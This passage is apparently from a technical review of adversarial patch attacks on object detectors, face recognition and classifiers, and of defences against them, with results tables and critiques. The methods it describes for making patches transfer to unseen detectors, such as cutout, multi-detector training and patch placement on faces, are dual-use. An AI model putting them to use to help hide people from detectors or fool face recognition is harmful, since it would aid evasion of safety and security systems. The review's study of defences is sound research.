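Huang and colleagues compare a patch that fits the quirks of one detector to a network that memorises its training photographs and then does badly on new ones. They therefore borrow three techniques that developers use to make networks generalise.

Data augmentation varies the training photographs slightly by cropping, rotating and recolouring them. ShakeDrop varies the detector. Many networks consist of blocks that each add a correction F to their input z, and ShakeDrop replaces z + F with z + kF. Half the time, k is 1 and the block works normally. Otherwise k is a random number between 0 and 2, so the patch is trained against slightly different versions of the same detector. Cutout varies the patch, with a 90% chance of covering a randomly placed square of it in mid-grey. The square's sides are 40% as long as the patch's. This stops the attack from relying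 on one small part of the pattern.

Huang and colleagues added each technique separately to an attack trained on YOLOv5.

| Technique | mAP left on YOLOv5 | Average mAP left on the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 48.3% |
| Data augmentation | 18.5% | 42.4% |
| ShakeDrop | 12.5% | 39.4% |
| Cutout | 6.8% | 32.5% |
| All three | 1.4% | 19.6% |

Augmentation makes the patch weaker against YOLOv5, the detector it was trained on, and stronger against the others, which is consistent with the original patch overfitting to YOLOv5. Cutout helps most on both counts.

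The last row may overstate the effect of the three techniques, because T-SEA also uses a smaller patch during training and lowers the learning rate more gradually. Huang and colleagues say that the first row already includes these two changes, but its numbers are identical to those for Thys and colleagues' unmodified method. With YOLOv2 as the source, most of the improvement came from the two changes, which alone reduced the average on the other detectors from 36.5% to 16.6%. The three techniques then reduced it to 9.2%.

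T-SEA patches also overfit to the photographs they were trained on. When a patch trained on YOLOv5 was tested on new pictures of people from COCO, YOLOv5 scored 37.3% and the other detectors scored 38.9%. The patch had lost nearly all of its advantage against the detector it was trained on.

### Two detectors instead of one

Training on several models is another way to avoid fitting a patch to one. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvAD, which optimises one patch on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN together. It adjusts the weight given to each detector during training, much as Wei and colleagues' agent weights its surrogates. The loss multiplies the average object confidence by a classification loss and adds a penalty on abrupt colour changes. AdvAD also uses cutout.

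SSD is the only tested detector that AdvAD wasn't trained on. This table gives mAP on COCO for AdvAD, for versions trained on other combinations, and for three comparisons. An asterisk marks a detector not used to train the patch.

| Patch | YOLOv5 | Faster R-CNN | SSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain white square | 53.8% | 45.6% | 52.1% |
| Thys and colleagues' method, YOLOv5 only | 25.2% | 33.6%* | 37.5%* |
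| T-SEA, YOLOv5 only | 28.2% | 34.4%* | 40.1%* |
| AdvAD (YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN) | 23.6% | 29.3% | 32.1%* |
| YOLOv5 and SSD | 33.1% | 33.9%* | 21.0% |
| Faster R-CNN and SSD | 28.2%* | 28.3% | 29.0% |
| All three | 22.9% | 29.4% | 30.7% |

SSD scores 5.4 points lower with AdvAD than with the best single-detector patch, and on VOC the gain is 2.5 points. This supports training on two models, but the size of the gain is uncertain. The patch trained on YOLOv5 and SSD did worse on YOLOv5 than the patch not trained on YOLOv5. T-SEA also does worse than the older method on all three detectors here, the reverse of Huang and colleagues' result. Differences of a few points may therefore depend on the test photographs or on chance.

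The components of Zhu and colleagues' attack hardly matter on SSD, although they credit each one with a useful role. Without cutout, SSD's mAP rises by one point, far less than the 16-point effect of cutout in Huang and colleagues' test. Training on a second source detector may already prevent much of the overfitting that cutout is meant to stop. Using fixed weights weakens the attack by 0.1 points. Removing the classification loss strengthens the attack on SSD, lowering mAP to 30.3%, but Faster R-CNN's mAP rises to 34.2%. The classification loss seems to strengthen the attack on a detector used in training while weakening it on SSD, which was not used.

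### Similar architecture and larger sources

Patches often transfer better between models with similar architectures. *DePatch* (2024) reports strong transfer within the YOLO and R-CNN families, but less between them. It suggests that R-CNN detectors are harder to fool because they consider many more candidate boxes and might still detect the person in any one of them.

Huang and colleagues' results only partly agree. T-SEA patches made on other detectors left Faster R-CNN with 30% on average and YOLOv5 with 31%, so the extra boxes gave no visible protection. Transfer within a family can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. A patch made on YOLOv5 left YOLOv3 with 16.8%, but a patch made on YOLOv3 left YOLOv5 with 58.0%, more than the 37.6% it left Faster R-CNN.

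Patches trained on larger models seem to transfer better. *Network transferability of adversarial patches in real-time object detection* (2024) found this pattern when it tested 280 patches on 28 detectors. Patches trained on the larger versions of YOLOv9 and YOLOv10 transferred best, and those two families were also the hardest to fool. Huang and colleagues' table partly fits this pattern: patches trained on the two "tiny" networks transferred poorly, but so did those trained on full-size YOLOv3.

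An attacker could also use augmentation, cutout and several source models when training a patch against classifiers. That might help the patch disturb the features of an unfamiliar backbone, but it would still be optimised to control the single label a classifier assigns to an image. To hide objects, it would probably also need an objective that suppresses features outside the patch, which is closer to what dispersion reduction does across the whole image.

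## How well do defences hold when the attacker chooses the position?

A defender can try to find and remove the patch, retrain the model on patched images, or run the model on several masked copies of the image and combine the answers so that no single patch can decide the result. The first two are harder when the attacker chooses the position, because the patch may be somewhere the defence doesn't check or where no training image had one. Masking can come with a proof that covers every position, but only for patches up to a given size.

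### Networks hardened against something else

Yang and colleagues tested PatchAttack, whose agent pastes squares of ready-made texture into an image, on two networks not hardened against patches. One was a ResNet-152 trained on images with faint adversarial noise. It also used feature denoising, which averages each internal feature with similar ones elsewhere in the image to cancel out noise. The other was trained on photographs with swapped textures, which should make a network rely on shape rather than texture.

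In this table, the untargeted attack could use up to four patches of 4% of the image, and the targeted attack up to ten patches of 2%.

| Network | Accuracy without a patch | Accuracy under untargeted attack | Targeted success (queries) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 72.8% | 0.3% | 97.6% (15,728) |
| Shape-trained network | 73.7% | 0.5% | 96.3% (17,443) |
| ResNet-152 with feature denoising | 61.6% | 1.6% | 84.0% (22,196) |

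The shape-trained network did not do meaningfully better than the ordinary one. The denoising network's failure is more surprising. A standard white-box attack that spreads faint noise over the whole image reduced its accuracy only to 45.5% after 100 steps, but PatchAttack reduced it to almost zero using only the network's scores.

Denoising made targeted attacks somewhat harder, but it seems to have made the network more sensitive to plain colour. Three coloured rectangles cut its accuracy to zero while covering 0.48% of the image on average, compared with 5.41% on the ordinary ResNet-50. Perhaps training against faint noise teaches a network to ignore fine detail and so rely more on flat colours and hard edges. The two networks also differ in depth, so this comparison can't establish whether denoising caused the difference.

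### Finding the patch and removing it

Wei and colleagues tested their face recognition attack against three methods that look for the patch and then repair the image. Local Gradients Smoothing smooths areas with many abrupt pixel changes. DW uses a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the model's output, and blocks out dense clusters of influential pixels. Februus uses Grad-CAM to find the most influential region, cuts it out and fills the hole with plausible content. The table gives the success rate of untargeted attacks.

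| Defence | FaceNet | ArcFace50 | CosFace50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.65% | 72.09% | 62.50% |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | 95.64% | 64.52% | 56.82% |
| DW | 81.71% | 46.10% | 45.45% |
| Februus | 93.28% | 66.22% | 46.88% |

The defences lowered the attack's success rate by between 1 and 26 percentage points. Wei and colleagues conclude that the defences don't weaken the attack effectively, but they discuss only the figures for FaceNet, where every defence had its smallest effect. On ArcFace50, DW stopped more than a third of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Wei and colleagues don't report how often the defences damage clean photographs.

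Their explanation is that a face model always draws on several parts of the face. A patch on an ordinary photograph may determine the whole decision and stand out in a heat map, whereas a patch on a face only slightly changes the importance of one area. The agent's tendency to choose positions near the eyes and eyebrows probably helps too.

This can't be the full explanation, because Local Gradients Smoothing also failed on ordinary photographs. With patches that each covered 4% of the image, the defence reduced PatchAttack's targeted success rate on ResNet-50 only from 99.7% to 97.5%, though the average total area of the patches rose from 9.97% of the image to 13.25%. PatchAttack's textures imitate the statistics of real photographs, so they may not contain the abrupt changes that the defence detects.

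Removal does badly on detectors too, at least when the attacker takes the defence into account. In *PBCAT*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested ten defences that don't use adversarial training, most of which filter the image or the network's features. They used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker optimises the pattern against the defended detector. An undefended Faster R-CNN had an average precision of 37.3% for people under Thys and colleagues' patch. With the defences, it scored between 19.3% and 64.4%, and two of them, including Local Gradients Smoothing, did worse than no defence. None scored above 6% against adversarial clothing, which covers most of the body, so blanking out the adversarial region also removes most of the person, even when the defence locates that region correctly.

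### Training against a generator that fights back

Adversarial training adds attacked images to the training set. Li and Ji do this with GDPA, their network that outputs a patch's position and pattern in one pass. The classifier T and the generator G play a game over a single loss:

```
min over T   max over G   E[ L(T(patched image), true class) ]
```

Training alternates between changing the generator's patches to increase the classifier's error and changing the classifier's weights to reduce it. Suppose patches near the eyes cause a loss of 2.0 and patches near the mouth 1.2. The generator moves its patches towards the eyes, and the classifier trains on them until their loss falls to 0.6. Patches near the mouth now cause the higher loss, so the generator moves its patches there, whereas a fixed set of patched images would have kept them near the eyes.

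Li and Ji compared this training with two alternatives, one using faint noise over the whole image and the other using the rectangular occlusion attack. Each cell gives accuracy without an attack, then accuracy under the strongest version of the attack named in the heading.

| Training | Faces, eyeglass frames | Traffic signs, stickers | ImageNet, patches of 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% / 0.0% | 98.7% / 24.3% | 76.6% / 0.1% |
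| Faint noise | 97.3% / 36.6% | 97.5% / 42.5% | 62.4% / 12.0% |
| Rectangular occlusion | 99.0% / 85.9% | 92.9% / 90.8% | 62.0% / 50.6% |
| GDPA | 99.6% / 94.9% | 98.5% / 94.6% | 62.2% / 53.2% |

GDPA training gives the best protection on all three datasets. It barely lowers clean accuracy on faces and signs, but on ImageNet it lowers it by 14 points, or by 10 if the starting accuracy is the 72.4% that the paper gives for the same network elsewhere. The other two kinds of adversarial training lower ImageNet accuracy by about the same amount. The small training set, with only ten photographs per class, probably hurts all three methods.

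However, in none of these tests does the attacker choose the position. The eyeglass frames and stickers stay in fixed places, and LAVAN, the ImageNet attack, uses random ones. The results show that training against patches moved to find a weak spot protects against patches placed without such a search, but the defence wasn't tested against an attacker who also searches.

### Do the two attacks use different parts of the face?

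Wei and colleagues tested attacks that search for the patch's position. They retrained three face models on adversarial examples and attacked them again, once with GDPA and once with their own reinforcement learning agent.

| Attack | FaceNet, before and after | ArcFace50 | CosFace50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPA | 100% → 51.49% | 88.19% → 13.30% | 73.27% → 11.66% |
| Wei and colleagues | 96.65% → 93.96% | 72.09% → 72.71% | 62.50% → 59.72% |

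Retraining was far more effective against GDPA than against the agent. After retraining, the agent needed 9 queries instead of 11 on FaceNet, and 20 instead of 27 on ArcFace50. According to Wei and colleagues, GDPA's patches usually land on the eyes, nose or mouth, so a model can learn to resist them there. Their own patches can appear anywhere else on the face, and they think adversarial training can't cover that much variety.

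This is half right, since the two attacks do use different places, but the agent's patches aren't widely spread. By the paper's counts, the forehead and the area between the eyebrows together account for 83% of patches on both FaceNet and ArcFace50, and 81% on CosFace50. A model trained on the agent's patches would have seen patches in those two neighbouring areas repeatedly, so it should have improved at least a little.

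A simpler explanation is that only one of the attacks could adapt to the retrained models. Wei and colleagues write that they used "the same GDPA" on these models. If that means the same trained generator, the models were tested on the patches they had learned to resist, whereas the agent started afresh on every photograph and received scores from the retrained model. Li and Ji's training game would have let the generator adapt as well. Wei and colleagues also don't make clear whether they trained each model on patches from the attack later used to test it, or how long the retraining lasted.

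The agent also has an advantage that doesn't depend on position, because its patterns come from surrogate models that the defender hasn't retrained. Rao and colleagues' tests on small images showed that position can still matter in training, though the gain didn't always justify the extra computation.

### Training a detector on patched objects

A photograph for a detector may contain many objects, so searching for good training positions takes a lot of computation. Li and colleagues calculate that Rao and colleagues' method would need n × k × (1 + t) passes through the network for each training update, where n is the number of objects, k the number of attack steps and t the number of positions tried per step. With five objects, ten steps and four directions, that is 250 passes. PBCAT, which Li and colleagues published in June 2025, needs one, because the same backward pass is used to work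 out the changes to both the detector's weights and the pixels.

PBCAT places a square patch at a random point inside an object's box, usually near the centre. If the patch were always in the same place relative to the box, the detector could learn to infer the box from the patch, which wouldn't help it detect objects without one. The patch's side is always about 28% of the box's diagonal, so the detector could still infer the diagonal from the patch's size. But each object has only a 50% chance of receiving a patch, so the detector can't rely on this.

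PBCAT then chooses which parts of the patch to change. For a person whose box is 80 pixels wide and 200 high, the patch measures about 61 × 61 pixels. PBCAT divides it into 64 smaller squares, averages the size of the gradient in each, and keeps the 32 with the highest averages, where a change would affect the detector most. It can change the pixels in these squares by up to 64 of 255 brightness levels. It also changes the whole image by up to 4 levels, so that every part is attacked at some point during training.

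The next table gives Faster R-CNN's average precision at detecting people. AdvTexture and AdvCaT are two kinds of adversarial clothing. In every attack, the attacker had full access to the defended detector.

| Training | No attack | Thys and colleagues' patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2% | 37.3% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Faint global noise (earlier method) | 95.9% | 56.1% | 30.5% | 39.6% |
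| Square patches only | – | 35.4% | 1.6% | 0.8% |
| Square patches and faint noise | – | 72.8% | 24.9% | 19.5% |
| PBCAT | 95.4% | 77.6% | 60.2% | 56.4% |

Training on square patches alone gave no protection, even against a patch. Adding the faint noise more than doubled the score against Thys and colleagues' patch, and choosing the small squares by gradient added another 5 points. The gradient step mattered much more against clothing. The squares do need to be chosen by gradient, since using 32 random squares gave a score of only 59.0% against the patch. Keeping 30% or 70% of the squares instead of half lowered that score to 51.3% and 63.0% respectively. The method is therefore sensitive to its settings, and because Li and colleagues compared those settings on the same three attacks, an unfamiliar attack might do more damage.

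Clean accuracy fell by only 0.8 points on the pedestrian photographs and rose from 86.4% to 92.5% on computer-made scenes. But the paper gives no clean score for COCO, the 80-class dataset used for training, so the effect on clean accuracy for other objects is unknown. Training Faster R-CNN took 44 hours on eight graphics processors, compared with 34 hours for the earlier noise-only method.

The gains vary a lot between detectors. Under Thys and colleagues' patch, average precision rose only from 53.9% to 58.0% on FCOS, a one-stage detector, but from 2.4% to 56.3% on the transformer DN-DETR. AdvTexture still reduced DN-DETR to 16.8%. Li and colleagues didn't test YOLO models because their training needs a backbone already trained adversarially, and none was available for YOLO. The nearest evidence is the 2026 retraining of YOLOv10, which gave only partial protection.

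Li and colleagues don't describe any of their test attacks as searching for a position. Thys and colleagues' patch sits at a set place on the body, and the clothing covers nearly all of the body. PBCAT may well hold up against an attacker who moves the patch, since it trains on patches in varying positions and on noise that covers the whole image, but no one in these experiments tried to find a position that the training had missed.

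### Why two masks can cover every position

Every result so far depends on which attacks the researchers tried. A certified defence avoids this dependence by proving that no patch of a given size can change the answer on a particular image. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) does this by hiding parts of the image from an ordinary classifier.

The masks have to be placed so that at least one of them covers the whole patch, wherever it is. *PatchCURE* (2023) explains the rule with a one-dimensional image. If each mask starts s pixels after the previous one and the patch is p pixels wide, the masks must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. For a patch of 2 pixels and steps of 3, that makes 4:

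```
pixel    1  2  3  4  5  6  7  8  9  10
mask A   #  #  #  #  .  .  .  .  .  .
mask B   .  .  .  #  #  #  #  .  .  .
mask C   .  .  .  .  .  .  #  #  #  #
```

The patch has nine possible positions, and in each one it lies entirely under one of the masks. If the masks covered only 3 pixels, neither mask A nor mask B would fully cover a patch on pixels 3 and 4.

Suppose the picture shows a dog, and the attacker puts a "cat" patch on pixels 5 and 6, which mask B covers. The defence classifies the picture with each mask alone, then adds a second mask where the answers disagree. This table shows all the combinations.

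| First mask | Alone | With A | With B | With C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | cat | cat | dog | cat |
| B | dog | dog | dog | dog |
| C | cat | cat | dog | cat |

Two of the three single masks give "cat", so a simple majority vote would return the attacker's label. PatchCleanser instead checks each minority answer by adding a second mask, trying each one in turn. With mask B in place, the answer stays "dog" whichever second mask is added, so the defence returns "dog".

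The attacker can't prevent this by designing a better patch. Whenever B is one of the two masks, it hides the patch and the classifier gets the same input as it would from the clean picture, so the attacker can't change row B or column B. A wrong minority answer under A or C always fails when the defence adds B, and the correct answer under B always passes. If "dog" is the majority answer, the defence discards the wrong answers and returns "dog" by default.

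So the defender only has to check the clean image. If the classifier labels it correctly under all three single masks and all three pairs, the guarantee holds for that image. These six checks cover all nine patch positions and every possible pattern, because A or C takes over B's role when the patch is elsewhere. Even an exhaustive search of positions like PatchMap's would find no successful attack on a certified image, provided that the patch was no larger than assumed.

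*Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) defines certified robust accuracy as the share of test images with such a guarantee. This is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, because the classifier may still correctly label an image that has no guarantee. For one square patch covering 2% of an ImageNet image, PatchCleanser reached a certified robust accuracy of 62.1% and a clean accuracy of 83.9%. Earlier certified methods reached a clean accuracy of only about 55%.

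The gap between 83.9% and 62.1% is largely due to how much of the picture the masks hide. A 2% patch on a 224 × 224 image measures about 32 × 32 pixels. With six mask positions along each side, the masks have to move in steps of 33 pixels and measure 64 × 64. Two of them can hide 16% of the picture, eight times the area of the patch, and the classifier has to be right for all 666 combinations. Using more, smaller masks would hide less of the picture but require more runs.

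The 62.1% figure applies to one square patch of limited size. PatchAttack usually adds several patches, which the guarantee does not cover. Xiang and colleagues also analyse two patches and other shapes, but each extension needs its own masks and certificate. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certification to multi-label classifiers, which name every kind of object in a picture, and still treats PatchCleanser as the best certified method for single-label classification.

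### Cutting the image in half

In object detection, a mask that hides the patch may also hide a small object completely. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) therefore draws evenly spaced vertical and horizontal lines across the image and runs the detector twice for each line, blacking out a different side each time. If a line doesn't cross the patch, the whole patch is on one side, and blacking out that side removes it. The defender doesn't need to know the patch's size or shape.

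In this example, the image is 120 pixels wide, with vertical lines every 20 pixels and a motorbike between pixels 60 and 100. The patch is 10 pixels wide.

| Patch position | Best clean part of the image | Motorbike still visible |
|---|---|---|
| 15–25, far from the motorbike | Right of 60 | All of it |
| 62–72, over one end | Right of 80 | Half |
| 75–85, over the middle | None with vertical lines | None |

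In the last case, the defence has to use the horizontal lines to keep the part of the motorbike above or below the patch. ObjectSeeker therefore has to check every position the attacker may use, and it certifies an object only if the detector would find it from the clean pixels in each case. This is why the defence works best against patches beside an object and worst against patches on top of it, where PatchMap also found classifiers most sensitive.

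The detector finds the same motorbike in many of the masked images. ObjectSeeker removes a box from a masked image only if it closely matches a box from the full image, and merges the rest. An attacker who hides the motorbike in the full image therefore can't get its boxes from the masked images removed as duplicates.

An earlier certified method, DetectorGuard, could guarantee detection for only about 30% of objects in VOC and 10% in COCO, even with a 1% patch far from the object. ObjectSeeker guarantees detection for two to six times as many objects, a gain of roughly 10 to 40 percentage points, but lowers clean performance by about 1%. It is also slower because, with five lines in each direction, it runs the detector 21 times instead of once.

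The guarantee is only that the detector will output a box of the right class that covers at least a set share of the object. A box around the entire image would qualify, although it would fail the usual overlap test for mAP. The guarantee also applies only to attacks that hide objects, so an attacker can still fill the image with false boxes.
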